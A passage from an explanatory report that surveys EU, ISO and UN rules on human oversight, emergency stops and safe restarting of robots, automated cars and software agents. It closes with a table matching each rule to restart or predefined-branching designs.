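Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override their output. Those people must also be able to halt the system in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. The article therefore requires a holding state, but it barely covers how the system should continue afterwards.

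The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed Article 14 without changing its wording. The article now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Most systems on the market before those dates will have to comply only if their design changes significantly. The regulation also removed machinery, including the packing robot, from the Act's direct scope. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. A surgical robot that counts as high-risk AI stays under the Act, although the Commission may limit individual requirements where medical device law protects people equally well.

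The European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, sets detailed rules for restarting machines. A machine may start, or restart after any stoppage, only when somebody deliberately operates a control meant for that purpose. In automatic mode, it may restart by itself if this creates no hazard. Releasing an emergency stop must not restart the machine, only permit a restart. The operator must be able to make sure nobody is in the danger zone, or the machine must be unable to start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning before it starts, with enough time for people to get out or prevent the start.

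RaC's side button would be hard to reconcile with these rules on a factory floor, because a person can let go of a button without meaning to. A handback that the machine starts itself, as in ThriftyDAgger, would have to rely on the exception for automatic mode.

Foreseeable human errors must not lead to hazards, so the staged wrong answers are a natural part of the evidence. If one control can trigger different actions, the machine must clearly display the action and, where necessary, ask for confirmation. Autonomous machines whose behaviour develops through learning must, where relevant, inform operators of planned actions and the reasons for them, in a form people can understand.

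For autonomous mobile machines, such as a driverless truck in a warehouse, the regulation also limits what a remote supervisor may order. The supervisor can only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state, and must be able to see its surroundings directly or indirectly to do so. The machine must still carry out its safety functions when following these orders. Under that rule, the road car in Austin would have checked for stop arms even after the agent answered "no".

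Manufacturers often meet such requirements by following a standard. ISO (2025) revised ISO 10218, its standard for industrial robots, in February 2025. Both parts have sections on unexpected start-up and on the "start/restart interlock and reset". A restart interlock keeps a robot still after a stop until somebody deliberately resets it. The part on complete robot installations also covers unexpected restart, transitions in work shared with people, and remote interventions. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the EU listed both parts in its Official Journal on 7 September 2026. Under the old directive, which applies until January, a robot that meets both parts now counts as meeting the legal requirements they cover.

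"Restart" here means that the robot moves again after a stop. A robot that waits for its reset and moves at the permitted speed can fully satisfy the standard even if it closes the lid without A.

The standard also sets how reliable the safety functions have to be. IBF Solutions gives the default for a protective stop as "performance level d", which corresponds to less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Nobody can show this by trials, since it would take about three million hours, or more than 340 years, without a failure. Engineers calculate it from the failure rates of the parts and how the circuits back each other up. No comparable calculation exists for a learned policy, so the stop has to work without relying on the policy.

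### Cars, surgical robots and software agents

UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else. When the system reaches its limits, it issues a transition demand, a request that the driver take over. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, normally no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand, and stops with its hazard lights on. After such a stop, the driver has to restart the engine before switching the system back on. As an entry check, the system activates only if the driver deliberately switches it on and conditions such as a fastened seat belt, no detected fault and a suitable road are met.

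In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of them, UN Regulation No. 185, applies to vehicles from light four-wheelers to buses and lorries. A companion regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, requires manufacturers to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, to write a safety case (a documented argument that the system can drive safely), and to monitor the vehicles after sale. Its terminology is still changing. A draft amendment from May 2026 replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with fallback to a "mitigated risk condition", so searching only for the older term may miss the relevant rule.

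Draft UN guidance also covers how such cars should respond to instructions from road-safety agents, such as police officers directing traffic. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a manufacturer could use remote intervention or let the agent drive the car. In the second case, the car would have to resume control from wherever the agent left it, perhaps on the wrong side of a cordon. Tests with only trained safety drivers would never produce that starting state.

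The FIA, a federation of motoring clubs, welcomed the new rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, but warned regulators not to underestimate the demands on people who have to supervise these systems. It also argued that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving.

ISO 10218 does not apply to medical robots. The closest guidance on their autonomy is IEC TR 60601-4-1, a non-binding 2017 technical report on medical equipment with a degree of autonomy. It includes a way to describe autonomy by who monitors the situation, who generates options, who selects one and who executes it. In these terms, the kidney robot generates a plan, the supervisor selects or rejects it, and the robot executes it if selected.

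Most of these rules do not cover a hotel-booking agent. Feng and colleagues suggest that governments could regulate the interfaces of software agents, starting with features that developers have little commercial reason to build. They also want safety institutes and independent evaluators to test whether a required control, such as a takeover button, works as intended. Evaluators could use the tests for duplicate answers and unfinished bookings for this with few changes.

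| Rule | Easier fit | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Predefined branching | The person sees the next action and can refuse it; a restart must announce each step to offer the same chance |
| Machinery Regulation, deliberate start | Either | A button press can start a restart or a chosen branch |
| Machinery Regulation, remote supervisors | Predefined branching | The permitted orders already form a short menu |
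| ISO 10218 | Either | It controls when the robot may move, not which step it takes |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Branching at the takeover, restart afterwards | The sequence of warnings is fixed, but the car has to read the road to continue |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Restart | No menu can list every road situation, though the safety case then needs more test evidence |
| IEC TR 60601-4-1 | Predefined branching | "Machine generates, person selects" describes a menu exactly |
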